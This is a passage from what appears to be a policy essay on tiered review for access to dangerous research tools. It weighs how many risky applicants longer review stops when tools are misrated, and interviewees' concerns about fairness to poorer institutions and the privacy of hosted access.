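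If 8 of the 10 dangerous applicants want tools in the top level, review stops 4.3 of the 10, compared with 2.6 when everybody gets half an hour. But if the developer has underrated some of those tools, so that only 4 of the 10 face the long review, it stops 2.8. Nearly all the benefit disappears, and the applicants who passed the short review would have a dangerous tool that everyone believed was fairly safe.

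Tiers can also be unfair. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, because the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Server access partly addresses the first concern, since a small laboratory can use a hosted tool without buying computers to run it, but it makes the second worse because the host can see what each scientist asks for.
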